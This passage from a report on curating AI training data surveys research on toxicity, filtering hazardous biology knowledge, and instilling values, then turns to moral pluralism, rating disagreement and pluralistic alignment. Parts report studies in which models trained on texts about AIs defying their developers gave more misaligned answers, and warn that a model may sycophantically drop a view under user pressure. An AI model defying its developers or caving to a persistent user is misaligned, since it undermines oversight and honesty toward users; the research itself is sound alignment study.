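Before any further treatment, more 4chan text in the training data generally made the models more toxic. The researchers then tried several ways to reduce this toxicity. The figures below show the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of text the models wrote in response to prompts from Toxigen, a collection of harmless and abusive statements about minorities.

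| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A request for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts some of a model's internal numbers, as it writes, away from a pattern associated with toxic text. After each of these treatments, the model trained on some 4chan text was less toxic than the other. With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% 4chan text and rose when the researchers added more.

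Li and colleagues think that a model trained on too few examples of abuse doesn't form a distinct internal representation of it, so attempts to suppress abuse either miss some of it or damage unrelated abilities. As evidence, they found that they could detect toxic text more accurately from the activations of models trained on 4chan.

A surprising result from Tice and colleagues fits this explanation. The model trained on extra examples of misbehaving AIs gave more misaligned answers than the ordinary model before post-training, but fewer afterwards. The benefit depends on further treatment, however. Without it, the model trained on 4chan would be more abusive than one trained without 4chan data.

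### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering can work very well for a different purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A looser version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in midtraining. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues later used the unfiltered model as the starting point for their ordinary model.

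The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on tests of the targeted subject and about as well on unrelated tests. They learned the missing material slowly, even with up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. Filtering withstood this training more than ten times longer than attempts to suppress the knowledge after pretraining did. The filtered models could still use the information if a prompt supplied it.

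The same approach seems to fail for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered text. These models didn't consistently keep their good behaviour through further training any better than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that knowledge and tendencies work differently. Specific scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily work them out. A model doesn't need such precise information to be abusive. It could learn contempt from novels, court reports and arguments about football, and no filter would remove all of those.

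This distinction remains a hypothesis, because nobody has filtered both kinds of text from the same data and compared the results under the same conditions. It also has to account for the results of Tice and colleagues, whose filter reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 31% even though misbehaviour is a tendency. Expectations about AIs may fall between the two, because they come mostly from texts about AI, which a filter can find by their vocabulary.

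If the hypothesis is right, a filter could easily make a model ignorant of the healer's remedy, because such specific knowledge may appear in only a few documents. Filtering out scornful remarks about village medicine would be much less likely to make the model respectful of it.

Adding text isn't always better than removing it, either. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false statements about the dangerous subject, hoping to confuse them further. This did no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the subject. They suspect the falsehoods were too scattered to form a coherent belief, and the models learned enough biological vocabulary to guess better on the test. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, used many documents portraying the same kind of conduct.

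### Do values have to come early?

The studies disagree about timing. Minder and colleagues found that reflections in midtraining did little for a model's values. Tice and colleagues found that good examples worked almost as well when they arrived late. They added the examples to a final stretch of one billion tokens, after midtraining, and the resulting model gave 15.2% misaligned answers after post-training. The model with good examples throughout gave 13.2%, although it had trained on about ten times as many. (Both figures are higher than the 9% above, apparently because these models didn't receive the instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest.)

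Differences between the tests may explain much of this. Tice and colleagues generated documents about the same situations that appear in the article questions, so a model could do well by applying what it had just learned. Minder and colleagues used dilemmas that their reflections didn't target. Late training may be enough to teach a model how an AI should act in familiar situations, while a broader change in priorities may need more time and more varied text. Researchers could check this by giving the dilemmas to the models that Tice and colleagues released.

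The studies also differ on whether later training erases values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that they added their documents to a model that had already learned to answer questions, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs before post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used far less text, about 5 million tokens compared with 5.5 billion. And their unrelated training examples didn't express compassion for animals, while Minder and colleagues got their best results when later training repeated the same values. A curator who wants a value to last should therefore probably introduce it early, show it in many situations, and include it in post-training.

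No single result here justifies much confidence. Pretraining each version took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so Tice and colleagues trained each one only once and couldn't measure how much two runs on the same data would differ by chance.

### What AI companies do

Some companies already train models on text about good conduct. Beam's developers, for example, used data about the principles their model should follow. *Teaching Claude why*, a 2026 article from Anthropic, examines how a model's behaviour changes when its training text explains the reasons for good conduct. Minder and colleagues list it among projects that add descriptions of well-behaved AIs, or written specifications, to training data. They also build on a theory by three Anthropic researchers that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them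 as the assistant. If this theory is right, developers have reason to care which characters appear in the training text, including those in fiction.

Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs, supplied by a group called Hyperstition, in some of their midtraining runs. A curator may prefer stories to invented news reports because a reader can recognise a story as fiction, but a model might not do so unless the text includes a clear label.

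Companies have been less open about what they remove. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result.

### The same method with other values

The three experiments that added values used similar techniques for different ends. One made models more willing to follow their developers' specifications, another moved them towards a broadly liberal and democratic constitution, and the third made them more concerned about animals. None of the techniques depended on the values being correct. Minder and colleagues could replace article 6.2 with praise for one-party rule, and the Qwen model could write 50 million reflections based on it. The farmer could generate 3,000 documents in which randomly chosen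 universities confirm the benefits of eating meat.

Nobody has trained models on two opposing constitutions and compared the results, so we don't know whether training would instill any set of values equally well. The experiment with bad examples suggests it might not, since those examples had a much smaller effect than the good ones. But the bad examples showed AIs defying their developers, and post-training then discouraged that behavior. A government or company that wanted to promote a contested ideology would also control post-training, so it could train for the same values at both stages.

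Tice and colleagues warn that others could use such techniques to give models "values held by bad actors", and note that the same is true of post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh want developers to disclose what they do to pretraining data, and people with different interests to help decide which values to include. Disclosure seems especially important for values that enter during pretraining, because users can't see the reflections or stories that shaped a model's answers. If a developer publishes its constitution and a sample of the text generated from it, the farmer and the vegan can at least see which of them the developer favours.

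## Is there a standard that people with different moralities could accept?

A developer who only discloses the values they chose gives neither the farmer nor the vegan a reason to accept those values. Philosophers and AI researchers have looked for standards that people could accept without first agreeing on morality. A curator might look for principles everyone already shares, follow a fair procedure, weigh several moral views by how likely each is to be right, or help people reach agreement by reflecting on what they care about.

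Suppose a curator has a collection of religious texts that condemn homosexuality. It includes Leviticus, which prescribes death for sex between men, and a recent sermon by a pastor who teaches that gay sex is a sin but that nobody should harm gay people. The curator can keep the texts as they are, label them or drop them. The pastor wants her to keep them as they are. A gay man who grew up in his church wants her to label them, but would rather she drop them than keep them unlabeled.

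### Principles that everyone already shares

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens with conflicting religions and philosophies could live under common principles of justice. He hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a truce that rests only on each group's interests. If the pastor accepts a label because his church is too weak to prevent it, he will probably fight it once the church grows. The agreement is more likely to last if he accepts the label because he thinks he owes his opponents fair terms.

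Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, applies Rawls's idea to AI. He argues that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could all consider fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if they found that theory, they couldn't persuade everyone of it by evidence and argument alone, so they would be imposing it on reasonable people who disagreed.

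Rawls was writing about states, which can jail people who disobey, whereas a dataset doesn't coerce anyone, and a user who dislikes one model can try another. But Gabriel worries that a powerful technology built on one moral doctrine could lead to domination. His worry is more serious if most people end up relying on a few models.

Gabriel's main candidate for a global consensus is human rights. Some people support these rights because they consider life sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between state and citizen, and others because they think rights promote welfare. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Some writers claim that different traditions also agree on more basic values. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis collected passages from Egyptian, Hindu, Chinese, Norse and other sources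 that praise honesty, justice, mercy and care for children.

The values that the pastor and the gay man share settle part of the case. They can agree that nobody should attack people for being gay, the pastor because he thinks God made everyone and the gay man because he thinks everyone has equal rights. They might also agree to keep the Leviticus passage in the training data, since a model trained without it couldn't help a gay teenager understand what his parents believe.

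It may matter that the two men have different reasons. Most political liberals think that citizens must justify a law to each other by the same reasons, according to *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, which defends the minority view that different reasons can be enough. The majority has a practical point, since some critics worry about how people would interpret a law they support for unrelated reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*. When a new case comes up, each side may extend the rule differently.

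Both men accept that AI should respect human dignity, but they disagree about what that means for the sermon. The pastor thinks that respecting people includes warning them about sin, while the gay man thinks that it rules out calling his marriage sinful. Gabriel warns that words like "dignity" may be "placeholders" that conceal disagreement. He cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents. The documents converged on five principles, including justice and privacy, but differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written more of the documents than any other group, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

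The 1948 United Nations vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights shows the same pattern. Saudi Arabia abstained because of the articles on marriage and on changing one's religion, not because it opposed justice. Lewis's list is more general, so it avoids such disputes but gives a curator less guidance. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* makes a similar objection to Rawls, arguing that few political questions are free of reasonable disagreement and that those few are highly abstract.

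So the curator can use a shared core to rule out a label such as "hateful" or "the word of God", but not to find the right wording. If she tried "religious teaching; believers disagree about whether it applies today", the pastor could complain that this makes a commandment sound optional.

### A fair procedure

People often accept decisions they think are wrong, as when a party hands over power after losing an election. This suggests that a standard could be legitimate because of how people made it. On this view, the pastor and the gay man don't have to agree with the curator's rule, as long as she arrived at it in a way that both could accept.

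Requiring that people could accept a standard is a weaker test than requiring that they have accepted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, philosophers in the social contract tradition had moved from actual to hypothetical consent by Kant's time. Hypothetical consent is easier to apply, because a developer can't ask billions of users what they accept, but somebody then has to judge what those users would accept.

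Rawls proposed a thought experiment for this purpose, in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and perhaps also to be under human control and to benefit the worst-off most. In our case, a person who might turn out to be either the pastor or the gay man would probably want to keep the texts, because he might revere them, and to label them, because he might be one of the people they condemn.

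But the pastor may refuse to go behind the veil, because he would have to set aside what he regards as God's command. The experiment will seem fair to people who already believe that everyone's convictions deserve an equal hearing, but it gives others no reason to adopt that belief.

An actual vote has other problems. Suppose a monk joins the pastor and the gay man. The monk would prefer to keep scripture out of commercial AI altogether, but he would hate a company's comments on scripture even more than its inclusion.

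| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastor | Keep | Label | Drop |
| Gay man | Label | Drop | Keep |
| Monk | Drop | Keep | Label |

Two of the three prefer keeping the texts to labelling them, two prefer labelling to dropping, and two prefer dropping to keeping, so whatever the curator does, a majority would prefer something else. A cleverer voting rule can't remove all such problems, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options meets a short list of mild conditions in every case. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that similar results apply to choosing an AI's values democratically. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, argues that although no voting system will ever be perfect, public discussion can still show which proposals are better.

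Majorities can also use a fair vote to oppress people. Voters in a country that punishes gay sex might keep the sermon and drop every memoir by a gay writer, while voters in a liberal city might drop both the sermon and Leviticus. A developer could exempt some rights from the vote, but to choose those rights it would again have to look for a shared core.

Deciding who gets to vote on an AI's values already requires a moral judgement. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that agreed principles are legitimate only if people's right to speak about them was recognised beforehand. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare letting affected people choose an AI's values with deferring to experts on ethics. They doubt that either is enough, partly because a democratic choice could still lead to illegitimate coercion. They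 suggest combining expert judgement with public participation and safeguards against a monopoly on AI. Public assemblies and community bodies are attempts to put such participation into practice.

### Spreading weight over several moral views

A curator who isn't sure which morality is right could treat this like uncertainty about a fact. She would assign each moral view a probability and score each option by how good it would be if that view were correct. She would then multiply each score by the view's probability and add up the results for each option. This makes most sense if, as moral realists think, a moral view can be correct.

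Suppose she gives a probability of 0.3 to a traditional religious morality and 0.7 to an egalitarian morality under which these texts do more harm than good. All the scores are invented.

| Option | Score on the traditional view | Score on the egalitarian view | Weighted total | Total if the traditional scores are ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | +10 | −5 | −0.5 | +26.5 |
| Label | +4 | +3 | +3.3 | +14.1 |
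| Drop | −10 | +5 | +0.5 | −26.5 |

With the original scores, the curator should label the texts. But the pastor could object that readers' souls are at stake, so the numbers in his column should be much larger. If the curator multiplies them by ten, she should keep the texts without a label. If salvation has infinite value, even a tiny probability that the pastor is right would determine her choice.

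The two moralities are hard to compare because they have no common unit. Within each view, the curator can say which options are better and perhaps by how much. But neither view implies how a lost soul on one compares with an insult to equality on the other. She can't find this out by observation either, though she could find out how many kilometres are in a mile that way.

She could avoid the problem by using only rankings. If an option gets two points for first place and one for second, weighted by the probability of each view, dropping the texts gets 1.4 points, labelling them 1.0 and keeping them 0.6. Dropping wins because rankings don't reflect that the traditional view opposes it far more strongly than the egalitarian view favours it. She could instead rescale the columns so that the best and worst options are equally far apart in each. Labelling then wins, however large the pastor's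 original numbers were. But this assumes that a question always matters equally on both views, which seems wrong, since the same scandal can be catastrophic on one view and trivial on another.

In a further version, the "parliamentary model", each moral view gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. The traditional delegates might accept a label in return for something they care about more. This could produce sensible compromises over many decisions, but someone still has to predict what the delegates would agree to.

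Somebody also has to choose the probabilities. If the curator uses her own, the pastor, who would give his view a probability of 0.99, has no reason to defer to her. Gabriel makes this objection to the parliamentary model. If she uses the share of people who hold each view, she is in effect taking a vote, and a view doesn't become more likely to be true just because its followers have more children. Steingrüber and Baum note that people are uncertain both about morality and about how to handle that uncertainty, and they see this as a gap in the justification that democratic approaches aim to fill.

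### Reaching agreement through reflection

Voting and weighting use people's views as they are. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) instead describes an attempt to find out what lies behind people's opinions and how their values could improve. The result is a "moral graph", a map with arrows from some values to wiser ones.

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as something a person looks for when choosing and cares about for its own sake. Suppose you want a restaurant where you can reconnect with a close friend. You need it to be open, but only for practical reasons. Looking for a place intimate enough for a good talk reflects a value, because intimacy is part of what you cherish in the friendship.

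The method works as follows:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks a participant what an AI should consider when it answers a difficult question. In the study, participants chose among a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, a parent's question about a son who won't do his homework, and a question about the weapons of the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
2. If the participant answers with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about choices in the participant's own life and what mattered in them. It then writes a card that lists what the person pays attention to. One participant wanted to help the girl find people with more life experience, and another wanted to help her make her own choice without pressure.
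3. GPT-4 writes stories about imaginary people who move from one value to another. Other participants read them and say whether the person became wiser. A value counts as wiser in a given context if it clarifies what was really important about the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one.
4. If most participants agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the wiser one. They then rank the values with PageRank, a method first used for web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked value.

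PageRank lets the judgements build on each other. If one participant thinks value A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, both judgements raise D's score. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to an employer who asks everyone for the best person they know and follows the chain of referrals, instead of having everyone vote for a candidate.

The researchers tried the method on 500 Americans who matched the country's population in age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within about 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which the values had no consistent order. When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89% called its position fair. In the abortion scenario, women who had considered or had an abortion most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the ranking as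 more judgements came in, but slipped slightly under a simple count of votes. This suggests that the method can find relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance, but it is a single example.

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show how well the method would work in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The sample wasn't chosen to match the religious makeup of even the United States, which matters for our case. Someone who thinks that moral answers come from scripture or from elders could also find the interview's questions about personal experience irrelevant.

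There are reasons to doubt the agreement among the Americans too. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed because the stories were persuasive. Researchers could test this by showing other participants a story in which someone's values change in the opposite direction. Each majority also probably consisted of only a few people. Each participant judged three stories, which makes at most 1,500 judgements, or an average of at most 15 per arrow. Finally, people who agree on how to advise a frightened girl may still disagree just as much about whether abortion is wrong.

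A curator could use the method to ask how an AI should answer a young man who is both gay and devout. The pastor might want to connect the young man with people who know his faith well, and the gay man might want to protect him from pressure. Both might think it wiser to help him find believers with whom he can be honest. But they would be agreeing only about an answer in one context, and a model may also draw on the sermon when answering a historian or a bully who wants help with a cruel message. The agreement does give the curator a reason to keep the sermon, because a model needs information about the church's teaching to help the young man think about it.

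### Is pluralism itself a moral viewpoint?

Someone who believes that mistaken views have no right to be heard could reject all four approaches. They would see pluralism as just the morality of tolerant people, which the curator is imposing on everyone else.

He is right that pluralism is a moral view. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes it as a "thin but durable normative commitment" to keeping real conflicts of value visible. *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* defends a theory in which each citizen may accept laws for their own reasons, but concedes that the theory's supporters must believe that their own account of justification is correct. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* explains that the philosopher Charles Larmore found a similar limit in John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty.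 Mill's principles are neutral between ways of life, but he justified them by the value of individuality, which many reasonable people reject.

A curator can still be neutral in a more limited sense. Philosophers have asked what it would mean for a state to be neutral between ideas of the good life, and three of their answers also apply to a dataset.

| Kind of neutrality | What it requires of the curator | Can she achieve it? |
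|---|---|---|
| Aim | She doesn't try to help one view of the good life win | Yes, but outsiders can't see her motives |
| Justification | She defends her rules without assuming that one such view is correct | Largely, and outsiders can check her reasons |
| Effect | Each view does equally well as a result of her choices | No |

A curator can't achieve neutrality of effect because almost any choice helps somebody. A label on Leviticus may lead some users to question their faith, and omitting the label may make others feel that their doubts about the passage are unusual. The curator would also have to decide whether equal success means giving a church with a billion members and a sect with a thousand the same amount of text, the same amount per member, or the same chance of persuading a user. Most defenders of neutrality set this kind aside, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's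 *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* cites an argument that they do so too quickly.

A rule adopted for neutral reasons can still favor one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of a state that promotes one religion to keep the peace, which is a neutral goal. Similarly, a developer could drop all sermons that approve of gay marriage because they attract complaints. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* proposes a different standard, "neutrality of treatment", which requires institutions to be equally accommodating to rival views. Under this standard, if the curator labels the pastor's sermon as disputed moral teaching, she should put the same label on a sermon that blesses gay couples. Anyone with access to the dataset could check whether she did.

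Perfectionists, who think a state may promote good ways of life, question whether neutrality is worth having. Joseph Raz, for example, accepts that there are many good but incompatible ways to live, but thinks governments may act against worthless or demeaning ones. A curator who shared his view and was confident that the sermon was wrong could label it "mistaken" and explain why.

Much depends on what it means to respect the pastor. Perfectionists can say that the curator respects him by giving him reasons, since he can change his mind. Martha Nussbaum replies that doctrines like his are so much a part of people's search for meaning that a government which denigrates them treats those people as less than equal. Her argument supports both the pastor and the gay man, whose identity is also at stake. This seems a good reason to describe the dispute in the label without saying who is right,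 at least if the developer serves users on both sides.

### Violence, falsehood and the limits of tolerance

Suppose the collection also contains a page by a cleric who urges readers to kill their gay neighbours, and a page that claims prayer can make gay people straight. If pluralism meant giving every opinion equal standing, the curator would have to accommodate both.

Rawls's version requires only that a principle be acceptable to all reasonable people, and he calls people reasonable if they meet two conditions. First, they are willing to propose fair terms and keep to them if others do the same. Second, they accept that careful, honest people will continue to disagree about religion and ethics, because evidence is complex, concepts are vague, and people's different experiences affect how they weigh values. So a would-be murderer can't veto the law against murder, and a racist can't veto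 a ban on discrimination. The pastor can meet both conditions while believing that gay sex is a sin, but the cleric fails the first because he offers his neighbours no terms.

Some philosophers think Rawls builds too many liberal values into the word "reasonable". Gerald Gaus requires only a respectable amount of good reasoning from each person's own starting point. His test includes many more people, but they may agree on much less.

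The curator still has to decide what to do with the cleric's page after denying him a veto. A rule against any text that prescribes killing would also remove Leviticus, along with many law codes and epics. She could distinguish a text that urges readers to attack people now from an ancient text that most believers no longer treat as an instruction. She might drop most pages like the cleric's and keep a few, clearly labelled, so that the model learns to recognise incitement. Both the pastor and the gay man could accept this rule.

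The claim about prayer, however, can be tested. Researchers can follow people who try to change their orientation, and major medical associations have concluded that such efforts don't work. As with the pamphlet that defended slavery, the curator can have the factual claim checked without settling the moral one. She can label this claim false and leave the pastor's moral teaching open, since he may hold that people shouldn't act on some of their desires.

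Rawls allows citizens to rely on the conclusions of science when these are "not controversial". It makes more sense to judge this by whether people who have studied the question still disagree after seeing the same evidence. If disagreement among the public counted, any group could make a finding controversial by objecting loudly enough. Under the stricter test, the number of human chromosomes would be settled, while some factual questions, such as how a new tax will affect employment, would remain open.

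Kazeev and Phan (2026) want to make limits like these explicit. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, they propose that AI should always meet a minimum standard of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, but otherwise allow for a wide range of legitimate values. Accuracy and honesty can work as a minimum in every country. Lawfulness is harder to apply to a model used worldwide, because gay sex is a crime in dozens of countries while others ban discrimination against gay people. A developer that followed local law might have to drop the gay man's memoir in one country and the pastor's sermon in another.

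## How can a dataset record moral disagreement?

The curator could ask people what they think of the pastor's sermon before she labels it. Most datasets of human judgements merge such answers into a single label, which hides who disagreed.

Suppose 30 gay people (group A) and 70 straight people (group B) rate the sermon. Thirty people call it harmful, 27 in group A and 3 in group B. The table compares the sermon with an angry political column that 9 people in group A and 21 in group B call harmful.

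| Way of combining the ratings | Sermon | Political column |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless | Harmless |
| Share of all raters who say "harmful" | 30% | 30% |
| Equal-group average | 47% | 30% |
| Disaggregated ratings | 90% of A, 4% of B | 30% of A, 30% of B |

A majority vote and the share of all raters each give the two texts the same result. The equal-group average, (90% + 4%) / 2 = 47%, gives them different scores because it weights each group equally, whatever its size. But a page that 47% of each group called harmful would also score 47%, even though the groups don't differ on it. Only disaggregated ratings, which keep each person's answer separate, show the difference.

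Disaggregated ratings also let another developer apply a different rule later, but someone still has to choose the rule. If the curator drops every page that most members of at least one group call harmful, she drops the sermon. If she applies the same rule to 50 groups, including conservative Christians, she probably drops the gay man's memoir too.

### Who disagrees, and why

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 social media posts and then answer questions about their own beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). People who thought that hate speech does harm rated them as more racist (0.53). The raters' race mattered less. On average, Black raters rated the posts 3.85 out of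 5 for offensiveness, and white raters rated them 3.59.

Conservative raters were less likely than others to call the prejudiced posts toxic, but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. The researchers also found that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, gave prejudiced posts scores that were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs. A detector that gives each post a single score can therefore reflect one group's judgments more than another's.

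In *DICES Dataset* (2023), many people rated the safety of each chatbot conversation. The dataset records their disagreement by storing the votes as distributions across racial groups, age groups and genders. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a standard field for raters' demographics that software can read, and uses DICES as an example.

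For a larger study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers that an unfiltered language model gave to prompts about gender, on scales such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. About a fifth of the answers that people found emotionally aware also seemed toxic to the same people.

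The study reports disagreement in 85% of cases, but it counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale, among an average of about three raters. By that standard, three people who picked numbers at random would disagree 96% of the time. Agreement within each group was also low, ranging from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A dataset that stored one label for each group would therefore still hide most of the disagreement.

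Grouping people by their values may work better than grouping them by demographics. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred short descriptions of people's values from their ratings and sorted the raters into clusters. The clusters predicted ratings far better than the same number of demographic groups did.

Ali and colleagues also tested whether the method used to combine ratings affects a model. They trained seven models to be less toxic, using the same ratings in five forms.

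| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging worked about as well, although an average hides who dissented. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority votes than for storing each person's rating. It also measured success only by GPT-4o mini's toxicity scores, although people's disagreement about toxicity was the reason for the study. *Data Curation for Pluralistic Alignment*, an earlier workshop presentation by Ali, Kocak and colleagues, says a related obstacle is that current reward models can't handle the diversity of values in such datasets.

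### Reasonable disagreement and error

Raters sometimes disagree only because one of them made a mistake, such as misreading a sentence or not paying attention. A curator can catch many of these mistakes by including attention checks, showing raters the same page twice and asking for their reasons. If a rater calls the sermon harmful because he thinks the pastor recommends violence, he may change his answer when someone shows him the sentence where the pastor rejects it. If two raters disagree about a fact, such as whether prayer changes sexual orientation, the curator can have the claim checked.

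Careless mistakes also tend to be random. If people had clicked at random, there is almost no chance that 27 of 30 gay raters and 3 of 70 straight ones would have called the sermon harmful. So a clear pattern suggests that the raters mean what they say, but it doesn't show that both sides are reasonable. In the study by Sap and colleagues, people with racist beliefs disagreed with others in a very regular way, yet most readers would say they were wrong about the posts. To call a patterned disagreement reasonable, a curator needs a standard from outside the data, such as Rawls's requirement that people offer each other fair terms.

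High agreement can mislead the curator too. In *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five annotators decided which of seven kinds of value, such as justice or information seeking, a text expressed. After long discussions of shared definitions, their agreement score was 0.85, about twice the scores in the German and American study. The tasks differed, since it's easier to say whether a text is about justice than whether it is toxic. But training also teaches annotators to apply the same rules, even if they think the rules are wrong. The curator could train the pastor and the gay man to apply the same definition of "harmful" and get nearly perfect agreement without either changing his mind about the sermon.

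### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, propose making the choice between raters explicit. Their method has four steps:

1. A developer collects ratings from people in different groups and keeps them separate.
2. The developer decides who should sit on an imaginary jury, for example six gay and six straight jurors.
3. A model that has learned how each rater tends to judge fills the seats with randomly chosen raters from those groups and predicts each one's verdict on a new text. It repeats this with many juries.
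4. The software averages the verdicts within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

If the predictions matched the real ratings of the sermon, an average of 47% of jurors would vote "harmful" on a jury of six gay and six straight people, the same as the equal-group average. With eight gay jurors and four straight ones, 61% would. The developer can change the verdict by changing the jury's makeup, so choosing that makeup is a value judgement. Using a majority vote involves the same judgement, but the voters are whoever happened to sign up for the rating job.

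The jurors are simulations of real people and may be inaccurate. If only five raters are Muslim women, the model has few of their ratings to learn from, and its predictions for a juror who is a Muslim woman may mostly reflect what other people think.

### Three kinds of pluralistic model

What a dataset should record depends on how the developer wants the model to handle disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralistic model, starting from a distinction between correct and reasonable answers. An answer is correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it.

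An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable. If W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to a question x, the model's output should be W(x). A *steerable* model answers from a particular viewpoint when asked to. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so that for every answer y

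P_model(y | x) = P_population(y | x).

The table applies these definitions to the question of whether the pastor's sermon is harmful.

| Kind of model | Its answer | Data it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralistic | Explains why some people find it harmful and others don't | Many people's answers, sorted into distinct views, and a judgement about which views are reasonable | False balance between strong and weak views |
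| Steerable | "Yes" when asked to answer as most gay raters would | Texts or ratings that record the writer's or rater's viewpoint | Stereotypes |
| Distributional | "Yes" in 30% of conversations, if the 100 raters are the population | Answers from a representative sample of a named population | Repeating harmful views as often as people hold them |

Developers can test an Overton pluralistic model by listing the reasonable answers and comparing them with its reply. If there are five reasonable answers and the model presents four of them plus a baseless one, it has covered 80% of the reasonable answers, and 80% of the answers it presented were reasonable. Drawing up the list is the hard part. By the definition above, the myth that we use only 10% of our brains would count as reasonable, because many people believe it. Sorensen and colleagues allow for extra top-down restrictions, for instance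 for safety, and suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has.

A distributional model is useful to a researcher testing a survey before sending it to real people. It is less suitable for advising parents, because two parents who asked the same question could get opposite advice by chance.

Researchers have begun to train models for the first kind. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several views. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise what those models wrote. But *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* warns that a model can cover the whole range of opinion across many users and still give in to the one it is talking to. If the pastor argues with it for ten minutes, it may drop the gay man's view. To prevent this, a dataset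 would need whole conversations in which the user pushes back and the assistant changes its answer only when the user gives a good reason.

### Community Alignment

Raters can only choose among the replies they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a loss, and a religious rater would like the reply to mention faith. If all four replies are secular, she picks the least bad one, and the dataset records a preference for secular comfort.

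Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this is a real problem. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For most prompts, they prepared three answers, one at each end of a value scale and a balanced one in between. The two main scales, taken from research on the World Values Survey, run from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. The polling company YouGov then showed 20 prompts to each of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between the three prepared answers and an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

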